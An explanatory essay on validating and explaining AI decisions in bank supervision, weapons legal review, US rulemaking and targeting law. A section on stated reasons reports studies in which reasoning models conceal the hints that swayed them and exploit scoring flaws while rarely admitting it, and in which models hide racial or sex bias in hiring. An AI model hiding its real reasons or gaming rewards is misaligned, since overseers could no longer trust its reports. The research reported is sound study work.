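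The framework also suggests how to test a system that has no theory to inspect. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) mentions red-team testing, in which people try to make the system misbehave, and using one language model to grade another's output. Mayer Brown notes that a bank may state an agent's limits in testable terms. The OCC adds that an action outside those limits may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. If the bank's agent may request documents but not waive fees, and it waives a fee for a customer who deserved it, the validator can record a failure without knowing why the agent did it.

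The OCC's framework does not bind banks. Mayer Brown notes that the OCC mostly writes about what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Greenberg Traurig adds that the framework has no mandatory scoring formula or fixed controls for each tier, and that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Examiners may still refer to it, so several law firms advise banks to prepare.

The OCC also discloses that it prepared the framework with SI's assistance and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. The note leaves out who the reviewer was, how long the review took and what it changed. An examiner would probably ask for more detail if a bank described its credit decisions this way.

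### British and state supervisors

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises UK banks, has set five principles for managing model risk. FIN.'s *BoE publishes policy statement on model risk management principles for banks* lists them as identification and classification of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. The principles resemble SR 11-7, but the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) covers only firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, so it does not apply to a smaller lender without that permission, regardless of how much AI the lender uses.

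Firms seem to support the principles but find them hard to apply to AI. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants called the principles pragmatic, but several also said their usual approach to validation could not last as generative AI and agents spread, because it was no longer feasible to understand how the more complex systems turn inputs into outputs. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. These firms have an interest in cheaper validation, but their staff also have direct experience of doing it. According to Legal 500, the FCA published its first examples of good and poor practice from firms' testing of AI in October 2026.

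In the United States, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released an AI framework for state examiners on 16 September 2026. National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* (2026) describes a guide with opening questions and document requests, an optional worksheet for ranking uses of AI, and supplements for nonbank lenders. Each state decides how far to adopt it. Alabama plans to use it in examinations from 2027, according to National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations* (2026).

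| Document | Who it is for | Generative AI and agents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (April 2026) | US banks, mainly those above $30 billion | Outside its scope | Guidance; no criticism for non-compliance alone |
| OCC framework (November 2026) | OCC examiners | Its main subject | A resource for examiners; no new requirements |
| PRA principles (in effect since May 2024) | UK banks that use their own models for capital | Firms discuss AI validation under the same principles | Supervisor's expectations |
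| State framework (September 2026) | State examiners | Included | Discretionary; no new requirements |

### Legal review of weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state conducts this review itself and does not have to publish the result or get an international body to approve it. The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, reviews weapons under its own policy.

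A legal reviewer of a weapon checks whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can aim it at a particular military target and limit its effects. The last check requires her to predict how the weapon will behave in normal use. For an artillery shell, she can look up how widely shots scatter at a given range. For software that picks out targets, she has to predict how it will classify future images. She needs to know how often it would mistake a water truck for a missile launcher, in what weather and terrain, and whether an enemy could cause the mistake with decoys.

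Showing through tests alone that a system rarely makes mistakes takes many trials. Suppose the developer runs 300 trials and the system never mistakes a civilian object for a military one. By a standard rule of thumb, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below three divided by the number of trials, or 1%. At forty targets an hour, a 1% error rate would produce a mistake about every two and a half hours. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake, all in conditions like those of the war.

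The air force's system might not require a legal review, because lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare". If it is not, the law requires a review of the bomb but not of the software that recommended the building as a target.

Updates are a further problem because a review covers the weapon only as it was on the day of the review. States generally accept that a significant modification requires a new review, which is workable when engineers fit a larger warhead every ten years. But suppose the air force retrains its software each month on new video. One update might find more launchers but also mistake more water trucks for them, and the average score could rise even as the legal position got worse. If the air force reviews every version, it may always be using an old one. It could instead have the reviewer approve a set of tests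 and error limits, and send the software back for review only when a new version exceeds those limits, though this works only if the tests cover whatever the update made worse. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons moved toward this approach by calling for renewed testing when machine learning changed how a system operates.

The Pentagon has recently put more weight on speed. On 28 September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should complete reviews of these weapons within ten days of receiving the required information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and they must use one another's test results. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

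Ten days may be enough to review a jammer or a net. Most counter-drone weapons are aimed at machines, and a base under attack has good reason not to wait months for legal review. The deadline also starts only when the reviewer has the required information, so a lot depends on whether that information includes test results from realistic conditions. The harder cases are systems that choose their own targets near an airport or a town, and systems whose software changes often. Someone has to decide whether an update is "material" before anyone repeats the tests that might show whether it is. The memo also requires a signed explanation for any rejected request, which could make refusing more awkward than approving for an official who is unsure.

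### What interpretability can offer a validator

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model produces its outputs. If it worked well enough, validators could examine a large model much as they once examined a scorecard.

Methods already exist for estimating how much each input contributed to a credit model's score. A common one uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose an average applicant has an 8% risk of default and a shop owner has a 20% risk. Only her income and her bank balance differ from the average. Her income alone raises the estimate from 8% to 10%, her balance alone raises it to 14%, and both together raise it to 20%. If income comes first, it adds 2 percentage points and the balance adds 10. If the balance comes first, each adds 6. The method averages over the two orders and attributes 4 points to income and 8 to the balance, which together make up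 the 12-point difference.

Figures for how much each input contributed to a score are useful to a validator. If postcode contributed heavily to thousands of scores, the validator would ask whether the model was using it as a stand-in for race. But the figures depend on choices that the method does not settle. To work out the effect of an applicant's income alone, the software has to assume some bank balance. It could use the average for all applicants or the average for people with the same income, and the two can give different answers. The figures also describe only what the model does, so they cannot show that a low balance causes default or that the pattern will last.

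Researchers have also begun to trace steps inside language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a small commercial model added 36 and 59. They found one path that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. A validator should therefore not treat an agent's account of its reasoning as a record of what happened inside it.

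The same researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had full access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a model from a supplier usually lacks. Such tools can help a validator find a suspicious pattern and design a test for it, but they cannot yet rule out other dangerous patterns. The validator may also have to start again after the model is updated.

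### Test results in place of understanding

Supporters of testing can point out that banks judge loan officers by how their loans turn out, because they cannot inspect the officers' brains. A theory can also give false confidence. Before 2008, specialists could read the equations that banks used to value mortgage securities, but many of those models failed when house prices fell across the United States. On this view, a system with a long, good record is safer than one with an elegant explanation.

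The case for requiring understanding is strongest when conditions differ from those in the historical data. SR 11-7 warned that estimates of loss can become too optimistic in good times because the data may not reflect harder conditions. The one-in-five score was accurate for past borrowers, but perhaps two in five would default in a deep recession, and no test on the earlier loans could reveal that. The mortgage models also support this case, because their assumptions were explicit and a critic could ask before the crash what would happen if prices fell everywhere at once. When a model combines several hundred data items, the only way to examine that question is to test the model on an invented recession and hope that it resembles the real one.

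The AI Consortium's members worried that dependence on a few suppliers could cause correlated failures across firms. If fifty banks each test the same supplier's model and find a 1% error rate, all fifty reports may be accurate without showing whether the errors will be spread over the year or will hit every bank on the day of a faulty update. SR 26-2 calls for banks to consider what their own models have in common, but no bank can see what its competitors use.

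More data would help with rare failures. Legal 500 reports that the FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. If firms comply, they could learn from near-misses, which are likely to be more common than failures that cause harm.

Testing can probably replace most of the need to understand a system when the system handles many similar cases, its mistakes come to light quickly and someone can correct them. An agent that requests missing loan documents meets these conditions, because applicants will complain if it asks for the wrong ones. The credit model meets them only partly. The bank gets plenty of results, but they arrive a year or two late and never include the people it refused. It is odd that the OCC's seven factors omit how soon a bank would discover a mistake, although the framework covers monitoring elsewhere.

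It is hardest to rely on measured performance with a targeting system, because each building is different, the enemy adapts, and nobody can reverse a strike. The air force using it may also never learn who was inside a building it struck, in which case it cannot count its errors. Until it can, its lawyers need some other reason to believe that the software will work outside the test range. At present they would have to rely mostly on limits on where and against what commanders may use it.

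## The duty to give reasons, and courts that review them

An agency can test a system thoroughly and still lose in court because it cannot justify a decision it made with the system's help. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Judges in the United States do this mostly from written records. They check whether the agency's evidence supports its explanation, and seldom ask whether the agency got the right answer.

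### How a US court reviews an agency

Federal agencies make most of their rules under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. An agency publishes a proposal, accepts written comments from anyone, and issues a final rule with a preamble that explains it and answers the significant objections. If someone sues, the agency gives the court the administrative record, which contains the proposal, the comments, the studies and data the agency considered, and the final explanation. Courts usually let the agency leave out drafts and staff advice, so that officials can argue freely before they decide.

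The court then asks whether the rule is arbitrary or capricious. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Regulators had cancelled a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, because carmakers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court found the cancellation arbitrary because, even if the regulators were right about the belts, they had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency also fails this test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or if its explanation contradicts the evidence.

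Courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers can't rescue it later with a better argument. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares during a reorganisation, and the stock-market regulator refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other holders. The Supreme Court set aside the order because the regulator had relied on earlier court decisions that did not support it. The regulator then reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

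The *Morgan* cases concern what the decision-maker actually considered. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for livestock dealers at the Kansas City stockyards, and the dealers complained that he had not heard the evidence. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary had to consider the evidence himself, though his staff could sift and summarise it. The dealers' lawyers later questioned him in court about how he had studied the record. In 1941 the Court ruled that they should not have been allowed to, because courts should not probe an official's mental processes.

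Officials have a duty to consider the evidence, but challengers can rarely check whether they did. Courts presume that officials did their work properly unless a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith. Challengers sometimes succeed, as in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Supreme Court rejected the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had contrived that reason after the Secretary of Commerce had decided to add the question.

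### A rule that a language model helped to write

Suppose a federal agency that pays disability benefits wants to cut the time people have to contest a stopped payment from 60 days to 30. It receives 40,000 comments, of which 31,000 are copies of a few form letters. A language model sorts the other 9,000 into 25 groups and writes a page on each group. Sixty of those comments are from rural clinics, which warn that they need about 45 days to send a patient's medical records. The model files these under "general complaints about delay". It then drafts the rule and writes in the preamble that no commenter offered evidence that 30 days would be too short. A senior official reads the summaries and the draft, changes a few paragraphs and signs the rule.

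| Material | In the record? | What a court can test |
|---|---|---|
| The 40,000 comments | Yes | Whether the agency answered the significant ones |
| The final preamble | Yes | Whether the reasons fit the evidence |
| Studies the preamble relies on | Yes | Whether they exist and support the rule |
| The model's groups and summaries | Uncertain, since the agency may call them internal advice | Usually nothing |
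| Prompts and rejected drafts | Probably not | Usually nothing |
| The model's version and test results | Only if the agency treats them as part of its basis for the rule | Whether the method was sound |
| What the official read and thought | No | Nothing, without strong evidence of bad faith |

The clinics could win this case without mentioning AI. Their letters are in the record, the preamble is wrong about them, and under *State Farm* a court can set aside a rule when the agency's explanation contradicts the evidence before it. A court would treat the mistake just as it would if a clerk had misfiled the letters. The model's overall accuracy would not help the agency much. A model that misfiled 1% of the 9,000 letters would misfile 90, and those might include all 60 from the clinics, because letters on the same unusual point tend to use the same words.

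The clinics would find it much harder to win if the model had filed their letters correctly and drafted a plausible reply, such as that clinics can now send records electronically. Even if no official had checked whether rural clinics can do this, the court would see a reasoned answer to a significant comment and would probably uphold the rule. The agency would point out that *Morgan* lets staff sift the evidence and argue that a model's summary is no different. The clinics could reply that the Secretary's staff at least read the evidence, whereas nobody at the agency read these letters. But they could argue this only if they knew that the agency had used a model to read them.

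People who challenge a rule in court will usually not know whether the agency used AI to write it. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) summarises work by Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, who points out that agencies do not acknowledge AI in specific rulemakings and that AI-written text can pass undetected. The prompts may not be kept either, because the National Archives advised in August that using AI does not automatically create a federal record, and left each agency to work out what to keep (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*).

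### AI in US rule-writing in 2026

ProPublica reported in January that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini model and had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel told staff that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the rules only had to be "good enough". A presenter claimed that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. One employee recalled that the document produced in his demonstration looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking but seemed to lack the text of the rule. The department has also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people are left to check the drafts.

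Other agencies use AI at different stages. The Treasury has reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analyses public comments with generative AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with such tools. The Center for Progressive Reform reports that the housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have used a tool called SweetREX in regulatory decision-making.

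According to Public Citizen, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, encourages agencies to expand their use of AI. But ProPublica found that neither this memo nor the administration's other AI directives explicitly called for using AI to write regulations. The memo's stricter duties apply when a system's output is a principal basis for a significant decision. An agency could argue that a drafting tool's output never meets this test, because an official decides what the rule will require. Agencies must also publish inventories of their AI tools, but the clinics cannot learn from these which rules a tool helped to write.

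A second memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying AI. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the usual procedure for commercial purchases makes it hard for agencies to obtain a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), training data or audit logs. It concludes that an agency generally cannot buy a model this way, use it in rulemaking and still comply with the APA. That conclusion seems too strong for a tool that only drafts text, since the agency can defend the text with other evidence. It is more persuasive where a model's estimate is the evidence, for instance if the agency chose a 30-day deadline because a model predicted that few people would miss it.

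A federal court has dealt with one agency that tried to play down the role of a model's output. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) helped cancel more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. They gave ChatGPT descriptions of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. According to the Miami Herald, a former DOGE employee testified that he had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term. Ascher (2026) writes in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" experience. The government argued that the exchange with ChatGPT had only provided context for the decisions.

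Judge Colleen McMahon rejected that argument on 7 May 2026. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She found that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia reports that she permanently barred the government from enforcing them. Her reasoning should make it hard for any agency to blame a model for reasons the agency has adopted. But she could rule on the prompts only because the lawsuit had revealed them. Ascher calls evidence this direct extremely rare in constitutional cases. In an ordinary challenge to a rule, *Morgan* would normally stop the challengers from questioning the staff who wrote the prompts.

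### A larger record for decisions made with AI

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes putting much more information about the model into the record. Caputo argues that agencies need expertise to handle complicated problems, but this expertise makes their decisions hard for courts and the public to follow. Courts therefore check procedure, which has become slow and expensive. A recent revision of the air-quality standard for fine particles changed one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble. Caputo thinks AI could make such decisions both cheaper to produce and easier to check.

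He would rely on AI more for some kinds of decision than for others. He is most optimistic about high-volume cases with fairly clear criteria, such as benefit claims, where errors can be measured by sampling. In technical rulemaking, he would use AI to organise and explain the evidence while experts make the judgement. He sees the most serious risk in choices between competing values, such as drug safety and patients' access to treatment. For these, he would have AI set out the options and who gains or loses from each, but people would choose.

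Caputo worries about "values laundering", in which a political choice passes for a technical result. Suppose the shorter 30-day deadline saves $20 million a year and causes 500 people to lose benefits they are entitled to. The agency is then accepting one such loss for every $40,000 it saves. If officials ask the model for a deadline that balances savings against hardship, it will suggest one, and the agency can call it an appropriate balance in the preamble even though no official considered that trade-off. Caputo would require the agency to identify such trade-offs in the record and explain how it made them.

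The same example shows that his categories overlap. A deadline determines who suffers when paperwork is slow, even though it looks like a technical detail. Disability claims, which he puts among the clearer cases, can depend on how much pain a person is in and whether an officer believes her.

Caputo calls his addition to the record a Model and System Dossier. For each system that an agency relies on, it would document:

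- what the system does, who reviews its output, and whether the reviewers ever in fact disagree with it
- its data, error rates and performance for different groups of people
- attempts to make it fail, and plans to monitor it in use
- what explanations it can produce, and their known limits
- changes to the system, the officials responsible for it, and any information that a supplier withholds

If an update significantly changed outcomes or the factors behind them, the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effects. Courts would also give agencies what Caputo calls "deference to audit". If an agency completed the required tests and had them independently verified, judges would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable, although a challenger could still prove a specific flaw.

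The dossier would help the clinics, because it would show that a model had sorted the comments and how often it erred. Deference to audit might not help them. Caputo opposes simply requiring agencies to translate AI outputs into conventional reasons, because agencies could make up convincing ones afterwards. But an audit measures how a system performs across many cases, while review under *Chenery* concerns the reasons for one decision. A sorting tool could pass its audit with 99% accuracy and still lose all 60 letters. Courts also could not impose the dossier themselves, because the Supreme Court barred them in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) from adding procedures to those in the APA. Congress or the agencies would have to create it.

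### Reasons owed to one person

A person who loses a benefit, a job or a loan needs reasons she can use to contest that particular decision. US courts have reached different results when the decision depended on a secret score.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned a Wisconsin judge who saw a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, before he sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The tool's developer would not disclose how it weighted the inputs. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because Loomis could check the facts that went into the score and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that a score must not determine a sentence, and that judges must receive written warnings about the tool's limits. A judge who reads these warnings still lacks the information needed to decide whether a particular score is wrong.

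Houston's school district used a private company's software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. The company kept its formulas secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores. The district also conceded that it would not promptly correct an error, because changing one score could change all the others. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could get them dismissed. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

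Disclosure could have solved much of the problem in both cases, because experts could have examined the formulas. It would have helped the teachers much less if their scores had come from an opaque large language model.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the CFPB's Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons that actually led to the refusal. It does not have to explain how its model works or why a factor matters. For example, under the regulation's official commentary, a lender that scores the age of an applicant's car must disclose that factor even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

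The shop owner's letter probably breaks this rule, because the officer picked "insufficient income" from a menu without knowing whether income had mattered. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that a lender cannot use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse. A 2023 circular added that ticking a reason on a sample form is not enough if the real reason is different. The bureau has since turned against such guidance, and withdrew 67 documents in a single notice in May 2025. But the duty comes from the Act and the regulation, which the circulars only interpreted, so the lender owes the shop owner accurate reasons with or without the circulars.

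A bank could use Shapley values to calculate which inputs counted most against a rejected applicant, but it would have to choose whom to compare her with. Under the commentary, the bank may compare her with all applicants or with those who only just passed, and the two comparisons can produce different lists of reasons for the same refusal. Both lists would be accurate, but perhaps only one would suggest a change she could make.

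The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow it. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

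The shop owner could use an explanation like this. Her bank could run its model again with different inputs and tell her, for example, that an average balance €3,000 higher would have brought her below the cut-off. The bank can do this without understanding the model, and an expert could repeat the test to check the answer. However, if the model has several hundred inputs, there may be hundreds of changes that would have had the same effect, and the bank decides which one to mention.

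### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

Language models can also write the explanation. Caputo suggests that they could give each person whose disability claim is refused an individual account of what evidence was missing, instead of the form letter used now. He warns that a model may cite factors that did not affect the outcome, and researchers have measured how often something similar happens.

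Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In another experiment, they trained a model in six settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It did so in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the settings its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

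Researchers have found that models' written reasoning can omit factors that influenced their decisions about people, as well as their answers to quiz questions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models job applications that differed in the applicant's apparent race or sex. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the employer and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such hidden factors in hiring, lending and university admissions. They found that the formality of an applicant's writing could affect a decision without appearing in the model's reasons.

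*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. It tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict what the model will do when the facts change slightly. Across 18 models and 7,000 altered cases, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the observer's unaided predictions and perfect ones. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, so they seem to contain some information about its behaviour that other models lack. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading. If that rate held for an agency that sent 100,000 refusal letters a year, 5,000 to 15,000 people would receive a badly misleading explanation and could prepare an appeal against the wrong reason.

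### The objection that human minds are opaque too

People also misreport their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. The experiment with hints had a very similar result. Caputo relies on this research when he calls human minds "true black boxes", and he notes that an officer who refuses a disability claim may not know her own reasons. On this view, it is unfair to require a model to give the true reasons for its decisions when the law has never obtained them from people.

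The usual reply is that the law does not depend on knowing what an official actually thought. *Morgan* discourages judges from asking, and *Chenery* requires them to judge the agency's decision by the reasons it gave. If those reasons are bad, the court sets the decision aside, whatever the official privately thought. The official is also expected to treat the next similar case the same way or explain the difference.

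The part of this reply based on *Chenery* applies equally well to AI. If an official adopts a preamble that a model wrote, the agency has to defend it, and Judge McMahon's ruling suggests that the agency cannot disown the reasons later. A court can also find that a statement in the preamble is false without knowing who drafted it.

Consistency is less certain, because a model does not normally retain the reason it gave yesterday, and a small change in wording may change how it weighs the facts. But a model is much easier to test than a person. Chesterman notes that one can rerun a system with slight variations to look for bias. An agency could change only the claimant's age in 1,000 old files and count how many results change, whereas an officer would remember the files and realize it was a test. To do this, the agency would need to keep the prompts and the exact version of the model, and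 the National Archives' advice doesn't guarantee that it will.

The reply is weakest where courts treat written reasons as evidence that someone thought about the problem. When lawyers and economists had to spend months on a preamble, they sometimes discovered that the evidence did not support the rule, and a sensible agency then changed it. In a few minutes, a model can write a fluent case for 30 days, and another for 90 if asked. The preamble still binds the agency, but its quality is now much weaker evidence that anyone weighed the alternatives. The presumption that officials did their work properly is harder to justify when the only sign of that work is a text produced in 20 minutes.

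For benefit claims and loans, courts could ask for evidence from repeated tests, which may be more reliable than an officer's account of her own reasons. The 30-day rule, however, is a single decision, so there are no similar cases to test. Unless the agency discloses how it used the model, the clinics' challenge depends on finding a mistake in the preamble.

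## Targeting law and the commander's judgement

The law of armed conflict regulates what commanders must check and weigh before an attack, but it does not require them to give reasons to the people they attack. Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a treaty adopted in 1977.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, which requires forces to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A railway station can meet this test while troops are travelling through it to the front and fail it a week later. If there is doubt about whether a school or a house is in military use, the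 attacker must presume that it is not.

The rule of proportionality in Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. A commander who reasonably expects three civilian deaths has not necessarily broken the rule if the attack kills thirty. But an attack expected to kill thirty civilians for a trivial gain breaks the rule even if no civilians die.

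Article 57 requires precautions from those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must give effective warning if circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

Distinction can depend on the commander's plans as well as on facts such as whether a building is a command post, so it is harder to hand to software than it looks. Whether destroying a bridge offers a definite advantage, for example, depends on where the commander means to send her troops next, and an image of the bridge won't show that.

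### Which states the rules bind

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. The treaty therefore does not bind the United States or Israel, whose wars provide most of the evidence on AI and targeting.

Customary law does bind them. It consists of rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. A 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross found that distinction, proportionality and the main precautions are customary. The United States and Israel accept the basic rules but dispute some details. For years the Pentagon rejected the presumption that a target whose status is in doubt is civilian, but in 2023 it revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are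 protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

### The reasonable commander

No treaty defines "excessive". In the *Galić* case (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers usually call this the reasonable commander standard.

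The standard protects commanders from being judged with hindsight, and several states wanted that protection in writing. Algeria declared on joining the Protocol that it interprets "everything feasible" as whatever is feasible with the information and means available at the time, according to the text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

The standard also leaves a lot of room for disagreement. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh civilian lives against military gains differently, and that commanders with different backgrounds might also disagree with one another. The standard therefore rules out extreme choices but allows a wide range of others.

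Decision-support software can hold a fact that would have changed the commander's mind without ever showing it to her. It isn't clear whether such a fact counts as information "available" to her.

### One target from start to finish

The US military's most recent published targeting doctrine, from 2018, divides targeting into six phases. The table applies these phases to the air force's strike on the enemy command post, which killed three civilians.

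| Phase | What the software supplies | What the commander sees | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set objectives | A map of enemy units and forecasts of their moves | Her own plan and the enemy's likely aims | The plan determines what counts as a military advantage |
| Develop targets | The label "command post", a confidence level and a priority | The label, the ranking and perhaps two images | Distinction and verification |
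| Choose weapons | Several bombs and timings, with estimated deaths for each | A short list with one figure per option | Precautions in the choice of weapon and method |
| Decide | A summary and a recommendation | The target, the expected gain, "three civilians" and a queue | Proportionality |
| Strike | Live video and alerts | What the operators pass on | Duty to cancel or suspend |
| Assess | A damage estimate from new images | "Destroyed", but often not who was inside | None specifically, though mistakes found here should inform later checks |

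The label matters most because everyone later in the process relies on it. Suppose the software scans 10,000 buildings in a city, 100 of them military. It finds 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, which is 99 buildings. More than half of the 189 flagged buildings are civilian, even though the software classified 99% of the city's civilian buildings correctly. A good analyst could remove most of these mistakes if she had time and some evidence other than the software's output.

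The figure of three deaths also leaves out information, because it may be an average. For example, if a family of ten lives next door and is home three nights in ten, the strike would kill either ten people or nobody. A commander who knew this could order surveillance of the house and strike when the family was away, the sort of precaution Article 57 requires, but the figure alone would give her no reason to think of it.

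### Why a score needs a price

The software could also do the weighing. A simple formula would take a strike's military advantage in points and subtract a fixed number of points for each expected civilian death, and the software would recommend any strike that scored above zero. Suppose striking the command post is worth 12 points and is expected to kill three civilians, while striking a supply bridge is worth 5 points and is expected to kill one.

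| Price per civilian death | Command post | Bridge | Recommended strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3 | 2 | Both |
| 4.5 points | −1.5 | 0.5 | Bridge only |
| 6 points | −6 | −1 | Neither |

The buildings are the same in every row. Better sensors could improve the estimate of deaths, but they can't determine how much weight each death should carry against the value of the target. Someone also had to decide that the command post was worth 12 points. Engineers might train the software on past strikes instead of typing in a weight. The software would then learn the weight that earlier commanders gave to deaths, including any commanders who gave them too little.

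US forces have used numerical limits on expected civilian deaths to decide who must approve a strike. In Afghanistan in 2008, urban strikes expected to kill 35 or more civilians reportedly needed approval from the Secretary of Defense, according to Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. A strike expected to kill 34 civilians to destroy one mortar would fall below this limit but still be plainly excessive.

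Setting an explicit rate for trading civilian lives against military advantage has some merit. Commanders already make this trade, and their private rates may vary with fatigue, anger or the nationality of the victims. Software would apply one rate throughout, and a lawyer could read it and object. But a government or a commander still has to choose the rate, and adjust it when, for example, a command post matters far more on the eve of an offensive. Choosing and adjusting the rate is the judgement that Article 51 requires, made earlier and by someone more senior.

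### The US doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine, the procedure by which US forces decide what to fire at. The document is unclassified but the Pentagon has not published it. Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report. A new chapter on the future describes today's systems as having a human in the loop and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

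A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The official was describing the present, so this doesn't contradict the new chapter. People could also disagree about which decisions are "critical".

If the officer is only on the loop, an attack can go ahead while they are busy, without anyone having judged whether the expected deaths are excessive.

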